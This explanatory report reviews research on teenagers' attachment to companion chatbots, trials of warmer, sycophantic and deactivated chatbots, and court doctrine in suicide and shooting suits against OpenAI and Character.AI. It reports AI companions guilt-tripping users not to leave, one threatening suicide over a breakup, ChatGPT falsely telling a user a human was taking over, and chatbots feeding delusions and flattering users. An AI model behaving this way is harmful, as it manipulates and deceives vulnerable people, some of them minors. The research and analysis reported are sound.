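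Florida's evidence makes it likely that some minors use companion chatbots compulsively and are harmed by it. It doesn't show how many, and it includes almost nothing about minors addicted to ChatGPT. OpenAI has data that could help answer these questions. It can see which accounts it believes belong to teenagers, how long those users spend on ChatGPT, and whether they are active at three in the morning on school nights. But those records wouldn't show whether a teenager had tried to stop or how the habit affected their schoolwork.

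### Studies that follow young people over time

In the best-known study of this kind, Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents in China twice and analyzed the results with a cross-lagged model. Roughly, the model showed that among adolescents who were equally dependent on AI in the first survey, those who were more anxious or depressed tended to be more dependent by the second. But among adolescents who were equally anxious or depressed in the first survey, greater dependence did not predict worse anxiety or depression later. Using AI to escape problems or for company, rather than for entertainment or learning, helped explain why anxiety and depression predicted later dependence.

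Two surveys are weak evidence against an effect of AI on mental health, especially one that might take years to appear or affect only a few people. The researchers also measured dependence on AI in general, so averaging across all kinds of AI could have masked a harmful effect of companion chatbots. Their scale classified 17% of the adolescents as dependent in the first survey and 24% in the second. Rates that high suggest the scale measures something much milder than addiction, and the rise may partly reflect how quickly AI became an ordinary part of school life.

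Research on phones gives another reason for caution. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* notes that in some studies with repeated surveys, smartphone addiction and depression each predicted the other. Longer studies of chatbot users could find the same pattern.

Newer studies mostly concern university students, and they often define dependence in terms of work. *Pathways* defines it as excessive reliance on AI for mental tasks, and measures it by asking students how much they rely on AI in their studies. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and unexpectedly found that those who were more dependent on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which in turn was linked to less anxiety. The authors don't conclude that dependence protects people. Their scale covers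 things like feeling insecure without AI and worrying about competition, so they say it may have picked out students who were working hard.

*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* covers emotional dependence in adolescents, but it surveyed them only once. It also has no data on whether dependence interfered with their lives, so it cannot distinguish a comforting habit from a disorder. There is still very little evidence about what happens over time to minors who are attached to companion chatbots.

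### A new disorder or an ordinary attachment?

Researchers who worry about chatbots often compare them with social media. An article from UMass Chan Medical School advises parents to watch for teenagers who spend more and more time with AI companions, put less effort into friends and family, get irritable when they can't use a chatbot, or turn to one instead of a person in a crisis. According to the article, society recognised the risks of social media too late, and chatbots pose a comparable risk. On this view, waiting for a diagnostic manual to recognise chatbot addiction would repeat the mistake.

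Other researchers object to the word "addiction". According to Namvarpour and colleagues, they argue that existing scales borrow from research on drugs, and that frequent use is harmful only if it causes distress or impairs a person's life. Most of the warning signs on the UMass list would also fit a 15-year-old boy with his first girlfriend. He spends more and more time with her, neglects his friends, sulks when his parents take his phone, and goes to her first when he is upset. In 2021 Liam Satchell and colleagues made the same point with a satirical study. They reworded questions from social media addiction scales to be about spending time with friends, and found that 69% of their sample were "addicted" to their friends.

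Young people have also long formed one-sided attachments. Small children have imaginary companions and teenagers fall in love with singers, usually without coming to harm. Namvarpour and colleagues think that a bond with a chatbot can be a modern form of pretend play, but that it differs in some ways because a chatbot answers, remembers and adapts to the user's mood. Unlike a girlfriend, a companion chatbot is also available all night, and its maker may earn more the longer a teenager stays. These differences are a good reason to study chatbots separately, but they don't show that a teenager who loves one is ill.

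If doctors mistake attachment to a chatbot for a disease, a lonely girl may get treatment for her phone use when she needs friends, or she may hide the chatbot out of shame, which 18 of the Reddit posts mentioned. If doctors dismiss the idea of addiction, a boy who can't stop may get no help until he has failed a year of school.

The sceptics seem to be right about the scales, which are too loose to diagnose anyone. But their own standard, that use is harmful when it causes distress or impairment, would cover the worst cases on Reddit. In a better survey, researchers would ask teenagers whether they had tried to stop and failed, what they had lost through their use and how long the problem had lasted, and would check some of the answers with parents and school records.

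Researchers could also learn a lot from what happened after Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Many teenagers reported distress, which could be withdrawal or ordinary grief at losing something they loved. If most felt better within a few weeks and went back to their friends, that would suggest an attachment rather than an addiction. If many moved straight to another companion app and kept missing school, the case for addiction would be much stronger.

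## What does simulated compassion do to the people who receive it?

Even if attachment to a chatbot rarely amounts to addiction, its words of care could still help or harm people. Researchers can test this more directly than they can test effects on suicide. They can randomly assign people to a chatbot that sounds warmer or colder and compare the groups a few weeks later.

### How a chatbot conveys care

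A chatbot can talk as if it had feelings, for example by saying it missed the user. Its maker may also advertise it as having feelings. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) quotes Replika's page in Apple's app store, which said that Replika "genuinely cares about you". A chatbot can also bring up details from earlier conversations, mirror the user's moods and opinions, and answer at any hour. Some companion chatbots ask the user to care for them or beg the user not to leave.

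Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions pushed for more intense relationships, claimed to need looking after and kept coaxing users to continue. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited participants on social media, partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the sample probably overrepresents dramatic stories.

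General-purpose chatbots have some of these features too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call a model "relationship-seeking" if it jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, confides in the user or shows an interest in the relationship. They had a language model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on this behavior, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

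The Florida Attorney General puts a lot of weight on ChatGPT's memory feature, saying it allows the chatbot "to simulate a real and 'personal' connection". Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving only some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier chats. Participants noticed the difference, but it had little effect on most of what the researchers measured, including mood and loneliness. Even without memory, the warmer versions seemed more personalised to users than the colder ones. The feeling of being known may therefore come more from a chatbot's tone than from what it has stored. But the study covered short conversations over four weeks, and the effects might be different when someone has confided in a chatbot for a year.

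### Comparing AI's sympathy with people's

People often rate a chatbot's sympathy above a person's. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies were the AI's and even when the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

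The participants judged single written replies offering sympathy to somebody else. Crisis volunteers normally work by telephone, where they can ask a question, wait, or soften their voice. The experiments show that GPT-4 wrote better sympathetic notes than the volunteers did, but they don't show that it would be better company during a crisis.

Knowing that a reply comes from AI can make it less comforting. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe another experiment in which people felt more heard by AI's replies than by human ones, but less heard when they believed that AI had written the reply. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out. For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, researchers gave 1,050 people medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. People who saw the human label rated the advice as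 more empathic than those who saw the AI label, by 0.27 standard deviations. This difference is small, since a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 58% of the time. Advice labelled as coming from both was rated about as low as advice labelled as coming from AI alone, so people seem to mind any AI involvement.

In real life, people can usually choose where to look for sympathy. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined misfortunes, such as a father's death, and chose a reply from a person or from AI. They chose people more often but gave AI's replies higher ratings. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so those who disliked AI contributed few of its ratings, which may have inflated its scores.

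Some users value what the critics dislike. Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their relationships with AI had been good for them. One man was tired of a therapist who kept asking whether he had tried the advice, and preferred AI companions that just listened. Another participant was grateful for a companion's help but didn't know whether its answer had been right or "just the answer I wanted to hear".

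### Relief from loneliness

Talking to a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In one experiment, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found that this helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot companion over a week. The benefit, which people tended to underestimate beforehand, seemed to come mainly from feeling heard.

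These are real benefits, and the experiments included comparison groups, unlike the survey of Replika users who credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. But the experiments measured loneliness only over minutes or days, so they don't show how people will feel after using a chatbot every day for a year.

### The MIT trial and Florida's use of it

Florida relies on a longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, a personal topic set each day, such as what they were grateful for, or an impersonal topic set each day.

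The researchers combined the three modes with the three kinds of conversation to make nine groups of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A clear difference between groups would be good evidence that the mode or the kind of conversation had caused it.

The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported a few such differences. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. People who used the voice versions seemed less lonely and dependent than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of mode or conversation type.

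The early differences may have been due to chance. Comparing two of the modes and two of the conversation types with a baseline on four outcomes gives 16 comparisons. If these were independent and neither mode nor conversation type had any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would be 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

Participants chose for themselves how long to use ChatGPT each day, and those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. Florida cites this result. Heavy use might have caused the loneliness, but a break-up during the trial could also have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this kind of confounding.

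Florida describes the correlation accurately, but presents it as support for its claim that chatbots are addictive. The state cites the paper by the title of its later version, yet doesn't mention that the randomised part of the trial found no effect. A reader who knew only that the trial was randomised could easily assume that the loneliness result came from the randomised comparison.

OpenAI can't use the trial to show that ChatGPT is harmless either. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial could not compare users with non-users. If ChatGPT had made everyone equally lonely, the groups would still have looked the same.

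*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial together with a study of ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users could hide serious effects on them. Very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. The pattern therefore also exists outside an experiment, but these users, too, had chosen how much to talk.

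### Making a chatbot warmer

Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm a language model's replies were. As a model chooses its next word, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list that made the replies warmer when they added it to these numbers and colder when they subtracted it. By varying how much they added or subtracted, they made five versions of the model, from coldly formal to very affectionate.

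In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others politics. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, which also happens in addiction.

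About 23% of participants showed that pattern. One more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm conversations were about personal matters. If that held for a popular chatbot, it would affect a lot of people. But the pattern is very far from a diagnosis of addiction, since someone could show it if they became slightly sadder at the end of conversations and slightly less impressed by them. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

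After four weeks, the warm and cold versions showed no detectable difference in their effects on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had had only one conversation, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

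The effects peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the most affectionate version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that peak. Companies could have reached that level without trying to make anyone dependent, because training models on people's reactions to short conversations would favour the kind of warmth that people like most on the first day.

### Trials that compare a chatbot with something else

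Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and larger trials have found effects half that size or smaller. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships more. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. So companions may not be especially habit-forming for the average volunteer, but many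 of the people in the lawsuits had sought out this kind of conversation themselves.

A chatbot that always takes the user's side may make contact with other people less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or argumentative chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people. But they felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this seemed to explain much of the difference in satisfaction.

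A fifth of a point is small, and the result compares two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show that using a sycophantic one is worse than using none. It does suggest that a company could lessen this effect by changing how a chatbot replies, though users may not welcome the change. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

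Another way to study established users is to pay them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely than the one-day group. The difference in loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. It was still there two weeks after the trial, but the researchers found no improvement in people's emotional state.

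This experiment gives better evidence than Florida's correlation does that using ChatGPT can make people lonelier, because the researchers chose at random who would stop using it. It isn't conclusive, because everyone knew which group they were in, and about 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts.

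Simulated compassion may have had little to do with the benefit of going without ChatGPT. Most participants (84%) used it most often for productivity. Some said that without it, they asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. A chatbot could therefore make people lonelier just by being useful, because they would have fewer reasons to talk to each other. People who had used AI for longer each day didn't benefit more from stopping, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more hours of use simply cause more loneliness.

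People who deliberately use chatbots for company may be different. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with people. The study lasted much longer than any of the trials, but participants chose whether to have a companion, and almost two thirds of them didn't return for the second survey. The researchers tried to correct for this dropout, but no correction can show what happened to the missing users.

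### Appeals not to leave

Simulated feeling most clearly serves a company's interests when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. They recorded the chatbot's reply to each farewell.

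In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional pressure. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The researchers sorted these replies into six tactics: complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, acting hurt, demanding an answer, ignoring the farewell, and holding the user back in role-play. The sixth app, Flourish, was designed for wellbeing and used none of these tactics, so companies can build a companion app that doesn't pressure users to stay.

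The researchers sent all of these farewells, although the paper's abstract calls them "1,200 real farewells". In three sets of real chats that the team examined, only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. If chatbots answered 37% of those farewells with pressure, users would encounter it in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person an ordinary farewell or one of five kinds of pressure. People could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

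| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average time the user stayed | Average messages the user sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-playing grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered it | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
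| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics worked, but the most emotional plea kept people for the shortest time. The hint worked best because people were curious. Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain why people stayed, although anger made some of them write more. Of 250 people who replied after one of the tactics, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

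In the paper's headline result, these tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent hardly any messages. The largest effect on time was 82 seconds. After months of attachment, the pleas might work better, since guilt depends on caring about the other party, or users might learn to ignore them. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company using them could also lose customers.

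This evidence matters more for claims against companion apps than for Florida's suit, because the researchers didn't test ChatGPT. It also doesn't show that anyone at these companies wrote the pleas. A model trained to play a devoted girlfriend may beg its user to stay because girlfriends in fiction do. But a company that learns of the behavior and doesn't stop it is responsible for that choice.

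### Children and adolescents

None of these trials included anyone under 18. Many researchers recruit through online panels that admit only adults. Studying children usually requires a parent's consent, and an ethics committee will be reluctant to approve a trial that might make a child dependent on a chatbot. Requiring consent also excludes some of the children it is most important to study, those who hide their companion chatbots from their parents. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who asked chatbots for advice had told nobody.

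The closest thing to such a trial is *I am here for you* (2025), an experiment with 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15. They read two conversations in which a chatbot helped someone with an ordinary social problem. In one it talked like a friend, and in the other it made clear that it was a machine. On average, the adolescents found the friendly version more human and more likeable, trusted it a little more and felt considerably closer to it. They rated the two about equally helpful. Those who preferred the friendly version tended to be more stressed and anxious and to have weaker relationships with family and friends.

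So the style that creates more closeness appeals most to the young people who may be most at risk from it, and who may also most need somebody to talk to. The adolescents only read the conversations for a few minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the friendly chatbot would have left them better or worse off.

Nomisha Kurian of the University of Cambridge argued in 2024 that children are especially likely to treat chatbots as almost human confidants. In research Kurian cited, children told a friendly-looking robot more about their mental health than they told an adult. A chatbot may then respond badly because it doesn't understand children's needs or their way of speaking. In one of Kurian's examples, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. Kurian drew on cases and earlier research, so the paper doesn't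 show how often children come to harm this way. The danger in the Alexa example also came from bad advice rather than affection.

Some of the findings on adults probably apply to adolescents too. Adolescents also like warmth, and there is no obvious reason why its appeal should wear off more slowly for them. Among the British adults in the study by Kirk and colleagues, the odds of having used AI for company fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, so a 20-year-old had more than twice the odds of a 60-year-old.

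The null results for adults' wellbeing are much less reassuring about children, because adults already know what friendship is like when they start talking to a chatbot. Anne Maheux, whom Florida quotes, worries that chatbots could teach young people to expect friends and parents never to disagree with them. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives this some support, since even adults became less satisfied with other people. Children also spend the school day with others who freely disagree with them, which might protect them, but nobody has tested whether that outweighs the effect of chatbots.

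### Is false compassion wrong in itself?

Some philosophers and psychologists cited by Wenger and colleagues think a chatbot's empathy is deceptive because the chatbot feels nothing. Others reply that empathy should be judged by whether the recipient feels comforted. On the second view, simulated compassion is wrong only if it does harm. Trials so far have found mostly small average effects.

The second view seems right about many ordinary cases. A widower who knows that Replika is a program may still like being wished good night by it. He is no more deceived than someone who cries at a film. We also don't usually blame a tired nurse who speaks kindly to a patient without feeling much.

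But the nurse will come back if the patient gets worse. Psychologists usually define compassion as including a wish to relieve someone's suffering, so a person who hears "I'm here for you" may reasonably expect someone to notice and do something. When ChatGPT told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over the conversation, it went beyond expressing a feeling it might not have and gave him false information about whether help was coming, which would have been wrong even if he had survived.

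Users may also become less sure that they are talking to a machine. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no such effect. Most people still didn't believe it, but a chatbot that keeps claiming to have feelings undermines any on-screen notice that it has none, and a 12-year-old may find the chatbot more convincing than the notice.

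The purpose of the words also matters. Telling a user that her companion chatbot needs her, when only its maker gains from her staying, exploits her kindness even if she loses just a minute. Chen and Hiniker call this a "relationship-based deceptive pattern". The same objection applies to an advertisement that says a program "genuinely cares", because the company has no good reason to believe the claim and makes it to sell subscriptions.

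Simulated compassion therefore seems wrong when it misleads people about something they would care about, or uses their affection to get something from them, whether or not it measurably harms them. This doesn't mean chatbots should be cold. The adolescents found the plainly artificial chatbot about as helpful as the friendly one, so they might lose little if chatbots were honest about being artificial. But they felt less close to the plainly artificial one, and a frightened teenager may need to feel some closeness before saying what is wrong. A chatbot could be gentle without claiming to love anyone, but nobody has yet tested whether teenagers in trouble would talk to one like that.

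## What must be proved in court, and what have judges decided?

To win damages, a plaintiff must prove every part of a recognised legal claim, not just that a company treated its users badly. Judges in the chatbot cases have mostly decided only whether claims can proceed. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot caused a death.

### The parts of a claim

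In a negligence claim, Adam Raine's parents would have to prove five things, and they would lose if they failed to prove any one of them. They would have to show that OpenAI owed their son a duty of care and was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. They would also have to show that this carelessness contributed to his death (cause in fact) and that the connection is close enough to make OpenAI legally responsible (legal cause). Finally, they would have to show that his death caused losses for which a court can award money.

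A judge usually decides whether the company had a duty, and that decision depends heavily on whether the company could have foreseen harm of this general kind. OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning makes the risk hard to deny, but the company published it six months after Adam died. His parents need evidence of what the company knew before his death, such as its records of flagged messages.

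A company may be more able to foresee one death than another in the same case. In the suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, Judge Richard Seeborg wrote that the risk OpenAI knew about "may not be the same" for both deaths, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A chatbot maker that knows many of its users are suicidal may have less reason to expect a homicide than a suicide.

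Plaintiffs can sometimes prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety law, an argument called negligence per se. Four of the first eight coordinated California cases use this argument, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers' memorandum, published with the San Francisco Superior Court order, cites the state's laws on aiding suicide and involuntary manslaughter. Even with this argument, the families must still prove causation.

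Damage is the easiest element to prove when someone has died. Relatives can sue for their own losses (wrongful death) and pursue claims the dead person could have brought (a survival action). Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT fed a delusion about mathematics, will have more trouble putting a monetary value on his harm.

In a strict product liability claim, the plaintiff has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California has a second test, which compares a design's risks with its benefits. Once a plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. That would help families a great deal, because OpenAI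 has most of the data.

A plaintiff usually also points to a safer design the company could have used. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that identifying one may be difficult with a language model, because no programmer wrote the harmful reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. But a family can criticise decisions that people made, such as turning memory on by default or letting a conversation continue after it was flagged several times.

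Safeguards that a company adds later can help show that a safer design was possible. In May 2026 OpenAI began to offer Trusted Contact, which lets adult users name someone the company may notify if the user seems to be in serious danger (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use such improvements to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from making them. California allows them as evidence in strict liability cases, which gives families another reason to call ChatGPT a product.

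### What is a substantial factor?

In California, a plaintiff proves cause in fact by showing that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors therefore still have to consider what the user would have done after a safer reply.

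Ayanian traces the test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned on a trip with another family. The jury found the adults negligent but decided that their negligence was not the "proximate cause" of his death. The California Supreme Court objected to that phrase because it could lead jurors to look for the cause nearest to the death in time or place. In a suicide, the nearest cause is always the person's own act, so the old wording would have favoured chatbot makers.

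The test is hard to meet for families who sue a company for failing to act. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, a California appeals court required proof that the patient would more likely than not have survived with proper care. Suppose a call to the police would have prevented 40 out of 100 attacks like the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The families in each case could show only a 40% chance that a call would have helped, so all of them would lose under this rule, including the families in the 40 cases where a call would have prevented the attack.

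A company that loses on causation may not have to pay all the damages. California juries can divide the fault among several people, including the one who died. OpenAI's argument that Adam broke its terms of use might therefore reduce an award even if it fails as a complete defence.

### When a suicide or a crime breaks the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation between someone's earlier carelessness and the death. They often treated a third party's crime the same way. Both rules concern legal cause, so a judge could accept that a death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and still hold that only the person who died by suicide or committed the crime was responsible.

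California's main exceptions for suicide come from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow said the defendants had threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. The court held that people who intend to cause serious distress can be liable for a suicide that follows. Careless people can be liable if they leave the victim unable to resist an impulse to die, but not if he understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself. Hospitals and jails can also be liable, because they have a duty to protect the people in their care.

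The exception for an irresistible impulse is awkward for families because, to show that a chatbot's reply made a difference, they want evidence that the user was still wavering when he read it. Adam's message proposing to leave something in his room so that someone would stop him is good evidence of that, but OpenAI could also use it to argue that he could still control what he did. The Raines may do better to argue that suicide was the danger ChatGPT's safeguards were supposed to prevent, so his suicide can't excuse the company for providing poor ones.

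The same reasoning applies to crimes. A landlord who ignores a broken lock can still be responsible for a burglary. The families have to show that the company should have expected something like the attack. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. That will be harder to argue about Tumbler Ridge because, according to the first seven suits, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026).

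### Must a company warn the police?

Even if a company could foresee an attack, it may have had no duty to prevent it. American law generally doesn't require people to protect others from somebody else's violence unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a student had told a psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him briefly, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim. A later state law limits this duty to serious threats against a victim whom the therapist can reasonably identify.

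OpenAI has told a federal court that it had no duty to warn anyone about the Florida State gunman, Law360 reports. The company has a reasonable case. Unlike a therapist, who has examined the patient, OpenAI has more than a billion users, many of whom write violent stories or make bad jokes. If monitoring users created a duty to report them, companies might also monitor less.

But OpenAI invites people to confide in ChatGPT, searches their messages for threats and employs people to review what it finds. It also says it contacts the police about credible and imminent threats. A duty limited to accounts that a human reviewer had already judged dangerous would avoid most of the objections. It could apply to Tumbler Ridge, but probably not to the Florida State shooting unless someone at OpenAI had read the gunman's messages.

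More recent Tumbler Ridge suits allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended reporting the shooter, and that officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, overruled it. OpenAI disputes this account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Emails and testimony could settle the dispute. If the allegation is true, it is strong evidence that the company foresaw the danger, but the families would still need to persuade a judge to recognise a duty and to show what the police would have done with a report.

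Courts can order precautions to protect people before anyone has proved a claim. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until 6 May, after his former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the harassment or that OpenAI had a duty to prevent it.

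### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service. The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, Focal News reports. Earlier rulings about social media support both sides. According to National Law Review, a California judge dismissed a design claim in 2023 because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge that year considered each disputed feature separately.

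Ayanian says that courts have typically treated software as a service. But the 1984 California case cited for this was about taxing software on punch cards, not about an injury. A court that treats a program as a service for tax purposes could still apply product liability law when the program hurts someone. The feature-by-feature approach seems more sensible for ChatGPT, since a missing age check is closer to a product defect, such as a missing guard on a machine, than a particular sentence about death is.

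If OpenAI wins this argument, families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless and will lose the advantages that California gives plaintiffs in product cases.

### Free speech and Section 230

In the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, the company compared the case to one about Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution", in which a California appeals court rejected parents' claim that the song had led their son to kill himself. Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' rights, but she wasn't prepared to treat "words strung together by an LLM" as protected speech at that stage.

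Unlike a record, a chatbot writes to one person, often about that person's own plans. California's Supreme Court has also rejected a free-speech defence when words created an obvious physical danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road. The court upheld a verdict against the station for the driver's death. A chatbot's messages urging a suicidal user to go ahead seem closer to the station's broadcasts than to Osbourne's record.

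Yet if companies had to pay whenever someone acted on a conversation about death, they might stop their chatbots from discussing philosophy, crime novels or the news. Courts could reduce that risk by holding companies liable only when the user had made a dangerous purpose clear. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida State shooting, is also contesting the free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In the messages published so far, the gunman was less explicit about his purpose than users were in several of the suicide cases.

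Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is a separate defence, which generally prevents people from suing an online service over material that someone else provided. This is why Facebook usually isn't liable for a user's post. An AI company could argue that its chatbot responds to users by merely rearranging what other people wrote. Plaintiffs can answer that the chatbot composes the reply, so its maker provides the material. They seem to have the better argument about encouragement, since nobody else wrote the sentences that ChatGPT sent to Adam Raine. The defence might be stronger when a chatbot only quotes a web page.

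### What a criminal case would require

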